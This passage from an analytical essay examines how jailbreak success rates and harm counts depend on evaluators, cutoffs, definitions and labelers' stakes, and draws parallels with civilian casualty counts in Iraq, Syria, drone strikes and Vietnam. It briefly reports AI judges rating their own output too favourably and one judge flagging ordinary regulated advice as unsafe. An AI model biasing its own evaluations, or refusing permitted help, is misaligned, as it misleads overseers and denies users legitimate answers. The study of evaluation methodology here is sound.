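| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation classifier | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| AI judge, 1–5 scale, no stated criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
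| AI judge, yes or no, no stated criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| AI judge, 0–10 scale, stated criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| AI judge, yes or no, stated criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The rates run from 1.9% to 7.7%, even though the evaluators agreed about most responses. All eight gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 that the annotator had marked as harmful, so most of the cases that matter for the rate were in dispute. When harm is rare, two evaluators can agree on nine responses in ten and still report very different rates.

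The judge with the 1–5 scale is a real example of a correct total despite bad labels. It marked 48 responses as harmful, the same number as the annotator, but a third of the responses it marked were harmless, and it missed a third of the harmful ones.

Two evaluators rank the models in opposite orders. The HarmBench classifier marked 23 responses from Llama 2 and 10 from Llama 3, so a researcher who used it would conclude that Llama 2 was more than twice as vulnerable. OpenAI's Moderation tool marked 18 and 40, which would lead to the opposite conclusion. The human labels show almost no difference, and the other six evaluators put the two models within one percentage point of each other. Once the researchers correct for the number of comparisons they made, the HarmBench gap could be due to chance, but the Moderation gap remains statistically significant.

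The two gaps have different causes. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 harmful responses, and 14 of those 16 answered requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. Some of these misses may reflect a stricter standard for what makes fake news harmful. The Moderation tool marked 34 of Llama 3's harmless responses as harmful, and 32 of them were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool is given only the response, and it flags refusals that mention bombs. No sensible definition of harm would include those refusals, so this gap is mostly error.

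The rate of harmful responses depends on the cutoff as well as the scores. Wan and colleagues counted a response as harmful if the 1–5 judge gave it at least 3, which produced the rate of 4.6%. If only a 5 counts, a convention they found in the literature, the rate drops to 1.3%. The 0–10 judge's rate varies only between 5.6% and 6.2% at different cutoffs, because most of its scores are close to 0 or 10. A reader who sees only the final rate cannot tell how much it depends on the cutoff.

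The human labels are the reference point, but they could be wrong. They come from one person, who wrote the rule after a pilot round and finalized it before labeling these responses. The researchers also ran a ninth evaluator, a classifier for toxic language, but left it out of the comparison. It flagged 3 of the 1,040 responses, none of them among the 48. Leaving it out was reasonable, since most harmful instructions contain no rude words, but the decision seems to have come after the results, as did the exclusion of Falluja from the 2004 Iraq survey.

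Large differences are much less affected by these problems. Wan and colleagues also tested a second attack, which succeeded between 66% and 97% of the time depending on the evaluator and the model. It scored far above the first attack with all eight evaluators.

### Doing what was asked and causing harm

In one example from the paper, a model asked for fake news produces a headline about a Tesla powered by pizza and notes that the story is false. The model has more or less complied with the request, but the story is unlikely to fool anyone. A search for refusal phrases counts the response as a successful attack, while a human reader may not.

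The disagreement is over whether to ask if the model complied with the request or if its output could cause harm. Wan and colleagues' annotator used both tests, depending on how serious the request was. For weapons or hacking, a response counted as harmful if it offered steps toward the goal, even if the steps would not work. For fake news or insults, it counted only if it could plausibly do harm. In one case, a model agreed to help make a bomb but then gave a recipe for sauce. This did not count as harmful, even under the looser test for weapons, because the recipe offered no step toward making a bomb.

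In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) describe definitions of a successful jailbreak that range from any response that is not a refusal to only responses that are correct, complete and usable. To apply the narrowest definition, they built an evaluator that checks each step of an answer against web sources. On three of four public benchmarks, it rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of sampled responses previously counted as successes.

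Wu and colleagues do not say that the narrow definition is the only right one, and there is a good argument against relying on it alone. A model that tries to help with a dangerous request and gets the facts wrong has still broken its rules, and a more knowledgeable model with the same willingness might get them right. The narrow definition is also hard to apply. The researchers tested their evaluator on 154 deliberately false answers that models had given instead of refusing. It still accepted 42.2% of them as successes, although the five other methods they tried did worse, accepting 57.1% to 95.5%.

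In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) measured how much each end of the range varies between judges. Eight AI judges sorted the same 900 responses into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The share they did not label as refusals ran from 38.4% to 61.4%, and the share they labeled compliant ran from 1.0% to 24.8%. Three small models caused most of the spread in compliance by labeling compliant answers as evasive. Without them, the highest compliant share was only twice the lowest. On another set of 900 responses, one of these small models labeled no answers compliant, yet it still agreed with the reference judge on 78% of the set because most responses were refusals.

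A tester should count compliance to find out whether a model follows its rules, but has to judge consequences to estimate how much danger its answers pose. Judging consequences requires a labeler who can tell whether the answer is right. Wan and colleagues point out that a person who can program can check a piece of code but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

### When two rates can be compared

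In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that success rates are comparable only if they accurately measure the same thing. They give the analogy of a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% of patients on the old one survive for three. These figures can't show which drug is better, however many patients took part.

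They found an equivalent mistake in a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. For the rival, they judged one response to each request. For their own method, they generated 392 responses and judged the one that looked most successful. If a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is:

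1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

The two percentages therefore answer different questions, and the gap between them does not show which method is more effective.

Accuracy is a separate problem. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the intended criterion from the judge used in practice. The intended criterion is the verdict an ideal expert would reach by applying the written rule. Testers cannot get that verdict for thousands of responses, so they use a judge that approximates it. Safety claims are about the intended criterion, but the published rate comes from the judge, so it also depends on the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate.

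A comparison of two models can be unfair even when the same judge scores both, because the judge may make different errors on each. In one of the paper's examples, half of each model's responses are harmful, and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly. Yet the harm rate it is expected to report is 46% for one model and 60% for the other. This happens if it catches 76% of the first model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second. In practice, researchers cited in the paper noticed that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's safe responses for harmful ones, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Some AI judges also favor their own output. Testers should therefore measure a judge's errors separately for each model, which also lets them correct the rates statistically.

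Test prompts can also be mislabeled as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts in the political category, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model can appear unsafe because it gave a helpful answer to a harmless question.

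In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) compared how prompts and scoring methods affect benchmark results. They took five benchmarks that all base their harm categories on the usage policies of major AI companies, ran every prompt set on 13 models, and scored each response with all five scoring methods. For one prompt set, the benchmark's own method rated 97% of responses unsafe, while the other four gave 45%, 35%, 29% and 12%. For 8 of the 13 models, changing the scoring method moved the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places in the rankings, but those in the middle shifted, and one model fine-tuned for finance spanned nine rank positions.

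The benchmarks also agreed much more about some harms than others. Their rankings of the models were closely correlated for fraud (0.84) but only weakly for political campaigning (0.37) and privacy (0.29). Similarly, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that six AI judges were more reliable on violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. One judge marked most of that advice as unsafe on the grounds that an AI model should not be giving it. A more accurate judge would not settle this disagreement, because it is about the rule.

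Human labelers also disagree on hard cases. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people label prompts that were hard for an automatic classifier. The annotators' agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their labels matched the original dataset's for 72% of the prompts.

### Who gains from each boundary

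A broad definition of a successful attack raises the success rate, which helps researchers who propose attacks because their methods look more powerful. A narrow definition lowers the rate, which helps developers and usually researchers who propose defenses. But defense researchers want a high rate without their defense and a low one with it, so they gain most from an evaluator that responds to whatever the defense changes. For example, a defense that only made a model apologize more often would score very well if the evaluator searched for refusal phrases.

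The two groups also face different standards of proof. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that an attack can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favorable conditions, while reviewers expect a defense to work across many models and attacks. A broad definition of harmful output makes the attacker's task even easier.

Developers have the most at stake because they test products they want to sell. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a structural conflict of interest in which the companies that decide whether their systems are too risky to release also compete on speed and market position. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers have reasons to present their systems favorably and disclose selectively.

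A developer also has considerable control over what counts as harmful. OpenAI's main measure for GPT-6 Astra is the share of responses that its own safety policies do not prohibit. One of its tests against deliberate attacks counts how often the model refuses to give unsafe help, while another scores whether a response could meaningfully assist a harmful request. The company warns that scores from earlier reports are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change. Anthropic reports a "harmless response" rate for Claude Opus 5. Both companies also measure how often their models refuse harmless requests, which is useful because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

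People who build evaluators also have a stake. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six evaluators on two sets of human-labeled responses. Each set came from a team that had also proposed one of the evaluators, so the team's labels and evaluator might share a definition of success. JADES ranked first on both sets, with 92.3% accuracy on its own team's set and 95.2% on the other team's. The second result is more convincing because the labels came from a different team.

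These studies show that success rates depend on definitions, but not that anyone chose a definition for gain. The researchers themselves changed the evaluator, the cutoff or the rule and recorded how the rate changed. Khan and Hadfield-Menell observe that regulations requiring safety evaluations often leave developers free to choose the prompts, scoring methods and thresholds, but this isn't evidence that developers abuse that freedom. Comparing the definitions in attack papers with those in defense papers, which Wan and colleagues did not do, would provide better evidence, as would comparing a test plan with the published report.

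Some of the existing evidence suggests that people choose how to measure harmful output for convenience rather than gain. Small AI judges are popular because they are cheap and run on a single machine. In Bin Safi's tests, they made attacks look far less successful, so researchers presenting an attack would be unlikely to choose them for gain. OpenAI made one of its tests harder for its own model by counting the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in every attempt in a series.

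### Settling the rule before scoring

Even a careful rule causes trouble if it is made after labeling has started. In Bin Safi's study, some models asked how to steal card data explained how to protect it instead. After one judge had labeled the responses, Bin Safi ruled that such answers were evasions, not refusals. The ruling was probably a good one, since it raised agreement among three judges on the disputed cases from 49% to 74%. But it also raised the share of responses counted as non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points, and together with two other late decisions it moved that share from 42.3% to 58.7%. The share labeled compliant rose only from 21.8% to 22.0%.

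A tester can find many of these cases in a small pilot, write the rule, and apply it to new responses. The rule should specify whether compliance is enough to count as harmful for each type of request, how to treat jokes, fiction and wrong answers, how many attempts the model faces, and which score marks a response as harmful. For fake news, it might count a story as harmful if an ordinary reader could believe it, and exclude an obvious joke.

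AI testers can save every response and score it again under another definition of harm. People who count the dead lack this advantage, since nobody can return to the Iraqi households of 2006 and ask a different question. If testers publish the number of responses at each score, along with the judge's exact version and instructions, readers can see how a different cutoff would change the number counted as harmful. To apply a different definition, readers need the responses themselves. If those are too dangerous to publish, the tester can give them to an outside auditor.

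## Choosing the labelers and recording their stakes

An air force holds the flight logs and video of its own strikes, so it knows things about them that nobody else does. It also has a stake in a low count of civilian deaths. The US-led coalition that began bombing the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria in 2014 was the labeler for its own strikes. It assessed reports of civilian deaths and published a total based on the reports it accepted.

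That total now stands at 1,475. Airwars, a London nonprofit that collects local reports of civilian harm, estimates between 8,264 and 13,360.

### Two counts of one air war

The running tally in Airwars' *U.S.-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria* gives the number of incidents behind each death toll. The coalition's toll comes from 368 incidents and Airwars' from 1,561, about four times as many. Airwars' minimum toll also includes about a third more deaths per incident, but most of the gap comes from decisions about whether to count an incident at all.

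The coalition's stated standard of proof was low. *The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the coalition called an allegation credible if it had "more likely than not" killed civilians. But its staff also tried to match each allegation to a strike in their logs, and they most often denied allegations because they had no record of a strike at that time or place. A family that knows a bomb destroyed its house, but not the exact time or coordinates, can have its allegation denied for this reason. Responsible Statecraft's *US quietly releases new report on civilian casualties* (2022) describes a batch of 68 cases, of which the coalition accepted 10, rejected 53 and set aside 5 as duplicates.

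Airwars cannot see the logs, so it grades the reporting. Its estimate includes incidents that the coalition has confirmed and those whose reporting it rates as fair. It leaves out incidents rated weak, contested or discounted, which together account for more alleged deaths than the estimate does. Adding the weak and contested incidents would raise the estimate to between 18,540 and 28,765 deaths.

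Classifying men as fighters cannot explain the gap. Airwars' minimum includes 1,729 children and 1,132 women. Even if everyone else in its records had been a fighter, the minimum would still be 2,861 deaths, nearly twice the coalition's total.

Airwars has a stake too, since it campaigns for affected civilians and a low count would weaken its case. The two counts are also not independent. According to Airwars, more than half of the incidents the coalition conceded in 2019 were ones Airwars had referred to it, so an incident that appears in both counts may have only one original source.

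### What investigators found on the ground

The coalition did not routinely send investigators to the places it had bombed, citing access and security. Khan and Gopal chose three areas of Nineveh province in northern Iraq (the centers of Shura and Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded part of eastern Mosul) and visited every site there that an air strike had hit while ISIS was in control, 103 in all. They interviewed witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of ISIS, compared satellite images from before and after, and checked each reported death with health officials, security forces or local administrators.

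Khan and Gopal still had to determine which strikes the coalition had carried out, because the Iraqi air force had bombed the same areas. Coalition analysts compared the 103 locations with their strike logs and accepted a strike as probably theirs if it lay within 50 meters of a logged strike. Khan and Gopal also tried a looser limit. The figure for all 103 sites comes from their interview in Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017).

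| Strikes included | Number | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 meters of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 (20%) | at least 21 |
| Within 600 meters | 65 | 15 (23%) | at least 54 |
| All sites, including Iraqi strikes | 103 | about 1 in 5 | 75 |

Loosening the standard of proof more than doubles the number of deaths attributed to the coalition but hardly changes the rate. The 50-meter limit was probably too strict. The analysts thought it unlikely that the coalition had hit Qaiyara's water plant, because the nearest logged strike was 600 meters away. Khan and Gopal then found a video of a direct hit on the plant, which the coalition itself had uploaded.

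By the coalition's own figures, 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or one in 157. Khan and Gopal's rate of one in five is 31 times as high. That multiple is uncertain, because their sample covers only built-up places, while the official rate also includes any strikes on open ground. The sample is also small. With 6 of 30 strikes killing civilians, a 95% interval for the rate runs from roughly 10% to 37%, although even the lower end is about 15 times the official rate. Khan and Gopal also had reasons to think the strikes they sampled were less deadly for civilians than the campaign as a whole. The sample left out western Mosul, where the bombing may have killed the most civilians, and all strikes after a December 2016 rule change that let more commanders call them in.

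The best comparison uses the same strikes for both sides. The coalition had acknowledged none of the 75 deaths.

Some of the deaths missing from the coalition's public total came from strikes on mislabeled buildings. In September 2015, air strikes on two neighboring houses in Mosul killed four members of the Razzo family. The coalition posted a video of the strike and described the target as a car-bomb factory. Within six weeks, an internal review had found the report of civilian deaths credible. The coalition still left the deaths out of its public total for more than a year, which a spokesman blamed on "an administrative oversight."

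Two generals answered this kind of criticism differently. Lt. Gen. Stephen Townsend, who had commanded the coalition, wrote shortly before the investigation appeared that critics often relied on scant information from questionable sources and could not match the coalition's assessments. Lt. Gen. Jeffrey Harrigian, who led US air forces in the region, told Khan and Gopal that his staff saw events from altitude while reporters talked to people on the ground, and that finding the truth would take both. More than a month before publication, Khan and Gopal had sent the coalition details of the specific deaths, including names, photographs and witnesses' contact information, but three weeks after publication they still had no answer.

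The *Times* later obtained more than 1,300 internal Pentagon reports on civilian casualties. According to WNYC Studios' *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths*, the newspaper also found hundreds of deaths missing from those reports.

### Drone strikes and the question of who was a combatant

In July 2016 the US government published a count of deaths from its drone and other counterterrorism strikes outside the main war zones. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) lists 473 strikes between January 2009 and the end of 2015, and puts the dead at 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a news organization in London, had recorded 380 to 801 civilian deaths.

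The government's explanation, quoted in *US Drone Strikes Have Killed as Many as 116 Civilians* (2016), was that outside groups may have counted as civilians some people whom classified information identified as combatants. The totals seem to support this. The government's minimum for everyone killed was 2,436. The Bureau's was 2,753, according to CRSS's *Obama Drone Casualty Numbers a Fraction of those Recorded by the Bureau*, a reprint of the Bureau's article. These totals are only 13% apart, while the Bureau's minimum for civilians is six times the government's.

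But the Bureau's minimum total is 317 deaths higher than the government's, and its minimum for civilians is 316 higher. The figures would fit just as well if the government had left about 300 civilians out of its count entirely. A list of individual strikes could show which explanation is right, but the official figures did not even give separate totals for each country.

The summary's rule for doubtful cases was fair. According to *US Drone Strikes Have Killed as Many as 116 Civilians*, the non-combatant range included deaths for which officials had an "insufficient basis" to call the person a combatant. But outsiders couldn't see how much evidence officials required before calling someone a combatant. That standard can make a large difference to the count. Khan and Gopal counted 43 civilians killed by air strikes in central Qaiyara: 19 men, eight women and 16 children. A labeler who assumed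 that every man was a fighter would have counted 24. Armies that reward units for enemy dead give their labelers another reason to make that assumption.

The gap was much smaller for 2016 alone. Purkiss (2017) reports that the government counted one non-combatant death in 53 strikes, while the Bureau recorded four to six civilian deaths in 49 strikes.

### Who labels AI harm

A company that labels its own chatbot's conversations is in much the same position as the coalition. It holds records that nobody else can see, and a high count of harms would hurt it. But it rarely does all the labeling itself, and the people and models it uses have different information and different stakes in the count.

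Crowd workers usually see one item at a time, with written guidelines. They are good judges of how ordinary readers will react, but most cannot tell whether a chemical recipe works. Their main stake is keeping the client satisfied. Munir and colleagues found that workers who check a machine's suggested label tend to confirm it if it looks plausible, because disagreeing takes more effort.

The wording of the question also affects labelers' answers. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 crowd workers rate how harmful AI-generated images were, once for themselves and once for other people. The workers consistently rated the harm to others as greater, so a company could lower its count by asking only about harm to the labelers themselves.

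In-house safety experts know the policy, the law and earlier decisions, and they may be able to see a user's other conversations. Their employer gains from a low count, but finding plenty of harm may help their team justify its budget, so it isn't obvious which way their stake would bias the count. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Homan, Serapio-García and Taylor, 2023), an early study from Google, compared the labels of more than 100 crowd workers with those of trust and safety experts on 350 chatbot conversations. The disagreements followed patterns in the structure and content of the conversations and in the reasons people gave. The researchers concluded that developers should not automatically treat the expert label as the truth.

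Researchers who build a benchmark know how they produced each response and which result would help them publish. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected human labels for 11,100 responses, then used them to test an AI judge they had designed. Its agreement with the human labels, corrected for chance, was 0.73, compared with 0.76 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much more expensive judge.

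Their procedure sensibly hid the models' scores from the final reviewers. But a label went to those reviewers only if the first annotator, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model differed by more than two points out of ten. A human mistake that both models shared would not be reviewed, so GPT-4o's agreement with the final labels is probably somewhat too high.

Developers have the most obvious stake in a low count, and they also see the most evidence, including every conversation, complaint and change to the model. They choose and pay most of the other labelers, so an annotator who starts with no stake in the count can acquire one by working for them.

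### AI judges and their own output

The tester chooses what text an AI judge receives, and the judge has broad but shallow knowledge. It earns nothing from its verdicts, although the company that built it may. But many judges rate their own output too favorably, a tendency called self-preference. This affects the count much as a stake would, because it biases the labels in a predictable direction.

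Self-preference is hard to measure, because a model that gives itself high marks may simply be good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes comparing the judge's scores for its own responses with trusted scores for the same responses. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, took a similar approach with 12 models, each of which both produced responses and judged them. For computer code, they could run tests to find out which responses had really failed. They then calculated:

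self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that a judge passes ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. They also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with no such objective answers, and compared each judge's scores with the majority verdict of a panel of five models. The last column below shows how many points out of 100 each judge added to its own score, after adjusting for how leniently it scored all the models.

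| Judge | Ratio on code | On the medical panel? | Points added to its own medical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | No | +4.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 6.0 | Yes | −1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | Yes | +1.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.5 | No | +10.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | Yes | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.8 | Yes | +0.2 |

GPT-5's ratio is less alarming than it looks, because 97% of its verdicts on code were correct and a few errors can produce a large ratio. The ratio may also be high because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. But when Pombal and colleagues compared only responses of similar difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty bands.

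The medical scores probably understate the problem for the panel's own members because their votes helped set the standard. Judge models can also favor other models from the same family. Gemma 3 4B added 8.5 points to one larger Gemma model's score and 5.8 to another's.

Not all models favor their own answers when they act as judges. In *UDA* (2025), researchers had models compare pairs of answers and found that self-preference ranged from −38% to +90%, with negative values meaning that a judge underrated its own answers. When the judges saw the names of the models that had written the answers, the larger models' bias shrank but the smaller models' bias grew, so hiding the names doesn't reliably reduce the bias.

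These studies measured the quality of answers, mostly from models that have since been replaced, so the size of the bias may be different for harm labels, though its direction is probably the same. Pombal and colleagues found self-preference particularly strong on criteria about emergency referrals, where a lenient verdict could hide real harm. A panel of judges from different companies reduced the bias but didn't remove it, and such judges can also share errors.

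A related judge matters more when the difference between models is small. Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, trained part of a safety system on 800 responses from GPT-4 and had GPT-4o score the system. GPT-4o rated 91% of the system's responses safe, compared with 17% of the original model's. Favoritism of the size in the table could not produce such a gain, and human annotators supported the result. The same favoritism could easily reverse the ranking of two models a few points apart.

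### Why annotators disagree

A labeler's background seems to affect harm ratings less than the item being rated does. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. They deliberately chose many borderline prompts. Features of the prompts, such as a risk to children, explained 27% of the variation in the ratings. Labelers' traits explained 2%, or 7% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits.

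Annotators who had experienced more online abuse or used social media more gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Li and colleagues note that their design limits how much the annotators' traits could explain, because the prompts ranged from harmless to clearly dangerous. All the annotators lived in one country, and they rated requests, not a chatbot's answers.

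Traits explain little of the disagreement, but some of the rest can be predicted from a person's other ratings. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 when it was given the group's average ratings instead. Some of the improvement may come from how people use the scale, since one person may rate everything high. But people also seem to differ in stable ways that age, gender and politics barely capture, so recruiting a demographically balanced group does not guarantee a balanced range of views.

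### Telling a stake from a viewpoint

An annotator from the group an insult targets may recognize the insult better than others do and also want the platform to act. People who know about a harm often have a stake in how it is recorded. Basim Razzo, who survived the Mosul strike, wanted compensation and a document clearing his family of links to ISIS. He also knew who had lived in the two houses, and his account was correct.

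Excluding everyone affected would discard some of the best evidence. A better approach is to compare labelers who have similar knowledge but different stakes, or similar stakes but different knowledge. Suppose two pharmacists label the same 300 conversations about medicines, and only one of them works for the chatbot's developer. If the developer's pharmacist marks far fewer as harmful, a lack of medical knowledge cannot be the reason, and the stake is the most likely one. If an outside pharmacist and an outside crowd worker differ, the likely reason is knowledge. In either comparison, a consistent difference across all 300 conversations would be much stronger evidence than a difference on one.

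### Many labels and one decision

Many researchers who study annotation want datasets to preserve disagreement. Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant, in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, found that safety labels contradict one another, that the usual ways of combining them leave the contradictions in place, and that combining them hides differences between demographic groups.

Majority voting can silence a knowledgeable minority almost completely. Suppose one annotator in ten recognizes a coded slur, and the company assigns five annotators at random to each conversation. The chance that at least three of the five recognize it is:

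10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

The company would label the slur as harmless about 99 times in 100, however many conversations it checked.

A filter has to block a message or let it through, and a public report has to give a number. Suppose five people label each of 1,000 conversations. All five mark 40 as harmful, three or four mark another 80, one or two mark 280, and nobody marks the other 600. The count of harmful conversations is 40 if all five labelers must agree, 120 if a majority is enough, and 400 if one labeler is enough.

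The company can meet both demands if it fixes the decision rule before it sees these totals and publishes the individual labels afterward. Airwars similarly gives one estimate and also lists, by grade, the incidents it left out. The rule can differ by type of harm. A single objection from someone in the targeted group might send a possible slur to a second review. A pharmacist should decide about a drug dose, because a vote among people without medical training is no use.

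### A stake statement

A stake statement is a short record published with a dataset. It lists who labeled the data, what each labeler stood to gain, and which other labels could be used to check for bias. The example below is for the chatbot with 1,000,000 conversations a month. The company and details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 conversations from one month, which a program drew at random |
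| Rule | The company's policy team wrote it after a pilot and fixed it before labeling began |
| Final label | Pharmacists decide conversations about medicines. For the rest, the majority of five crowd workers decides, except that in-house experts settle three-to-two splits |
| Removed cases | The policy team removed 37 conversations to protect users' privacy; an outside auditor has read them |
| Disagreement | The dataset includes every individual label and the type of labeler who gave it |

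| Labeler | Labels | Sees and knows | Stake and likely direction | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 9,700 conversations, five workers each | The conversation and the rule; no specialist training | Pay and future work; toward whatever they think the company wants | Their pay does not depend on agreeing with anyone |
| In-house safety experts | 600 three-to-two splits | Also the user's history and earlier decisions | Salary and company shares; toward a low count | Outside reviewers relabel 100 of the 600 without seeing the experts' decisions |
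| Pharmacists | 300 conversations about medicines | The conversation and the rule; safe doses and interactions | A fixed fee, paid in advance; no known direction | A university chose them, and three label each conversation |
| AI judge | All 10,000, as a trial that does not affect the total | The conversation and the rule; broad but unreliable knowledge | The company built both the judge and the chatbot; toward a low count | Another company's model labels the same conversations |
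| The company | None directly, but it wrote the rule and hired the labelers | All records | Sales and legal exposure; toward a low count | The auditor can read every label and every version of the rule |

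## Detecting labels that drift with rewards

Even if a company chooses its labelers carefully and records their stakes, it can give them a new stake by setting a target for the count. Incentive-driven label drift is a change over time in how labelers label similar cases, caused by rewards tied to the count. Drift distorts the trend, which is usually what managers, generals and regulators watch, whereas a constant bias gets the level of harm wrong but can leave the trend roughly right.

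### How a target changes the labels

Of the chatbot's 1,000,000 conversations a month, 2,000 are harmful under the written rule. Suppose 800 of these are severe, such as advice to take a lethal dose, and 1,200 are borderline, such as diet tips that are risky only for some users. For simplicity, the labelers in this example mark every severe case and no harmless ones. In January they also mark 80% of the borderline cases. The company then promises the safety team a bonus if the monthly count falls below 1,100.

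The count can fall without anyone lying. A labeler who would once have marked a borderline conversation as harmful now looks for a reason not to, and can usually find one in the written rule. Supervisors settle disputes the same way. New staff learn from recent decisions, so they assume the narrower reading of the rule is normal, and after a few months hardly anyone on the team remembers applying it differently.

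| Month | Borderline cases marked harmful | Severe labels | Borderline labels | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80% | 800 | 960 | 1,760 |
| February | 65% | 800 | 780 | 1,580 |
| March | 50% | 800 | 600 | 1,400 |
| April | 35% | 800 | 420 | 1,220 |
| May | 20% | 800 | 240 | 1,040 |

The count falls by 41%, although users had 2,000 harmful conversations in every month. The labelers' sensitivity has dropped from 88% to 52%.

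An ordinary quality check would miss this. If May's labelers relabeled all of January's conversations, they would disagree with the old labels on 720 of 1,000,000, an agreement rate of 99.93%.

Rewards can also push a count up, for example if a company pays reviewers for each harmful conversation they find. Armies that reward enemy deaths have the same problem, with far worse consequences.

### Body counts in Vietnam

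The United States had no advancing front line in Vietnam to show that it was winning, so its commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020), a study mainly of Colombia, cites histories of the war in which officers needed high body counts for promotion and set quotas for their units. Soldiers with confirmed kills could earn three days at the beach. When a body had no weapon and its status was in doubt, some troops used the rule of thumb that anyone dead and Vietnamese was Viet Cong, a communist guerrilla. Each civilian they relabeled this way raised the enemy total and lowered the civilian one.

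In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general turned political scientist, sent an anonymous questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam. According to Jones (2026), 64% of them completed it. Of those respondents, 61% said body counts were "often inflated," and 55% called the kill ratio (enemy dead per American killed) a misleading way to estimate progress. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes one general who wrote that many commanders filed false reports to avoid losing their commands.

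These generals had received such reports and passed them on, so they had little to gain by calling them false, though each could blame somebody else. Their answers don't show how large the inflation was, or how much of it came from counting dead civilians rather than bodies that never existed.

Captured weapons provide a rough check on body counts. From December 1968 to May 1969, the Ninth Infantry Division fought Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta, a crowded farming region. *A My Lai a Month* (Turse, 2008) reports that the division claimed 10,899 enemy dead and lost 267 Americans but captured only 748 weapons, or almost 15 claimed deaths for each weapon. These totals are not in dispute, and Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation SPEEDY EXPRESS Begins* gives nearly the same figures.

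Soldiers could invent bodies more easily than weapons because they had to hand in any weapon they reported. A sergeant from the division explained the shortage of weapons in an anonymous letter to the Army's chief of staff in 1970. He wrote that troops would say a dead man's weapon had been destroyed by bullets or dropped in a canal, even where the canals were dry.

The US command told *Newsweek* that many of the dead were unarmed guerrillas. It also confirmed that helicopters had inflicted a high percentage of the casualties, and that a high percentage had died at night. Helicopter attacks at night are a better explanation for the missing weapons, since a crew firing in the dark would rarely land to collect them. But the crew would also have had trouble telling a guerrilla from a farmer, which makes the body count less believable. A battalion commander in the division later wrote that it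 had captured fewer weapons per enemy killed than any other division in Vietnam.

The ratio cannot show how many of the dead were civilians. One US official put the number as high as 5,000, and excluding them would still leave about eight bodies for each weapon. Records from a single provincial hospital add some independent evidence. US firepower had wounded 76% of the 1,882 war-injured civilians the hospital treated during the operation.

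An internal Army report from 1970 found that where leave and decorations depended on the body count, the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to report every Vietnamese casualty as an enemy, "would seem to be practically irresistible." But Ira Hunt, a senior officer in the division, told Turse he found it unbelievable that people would shoot civilians just to increase a body count.

### Colombia: when the reward produces the harm

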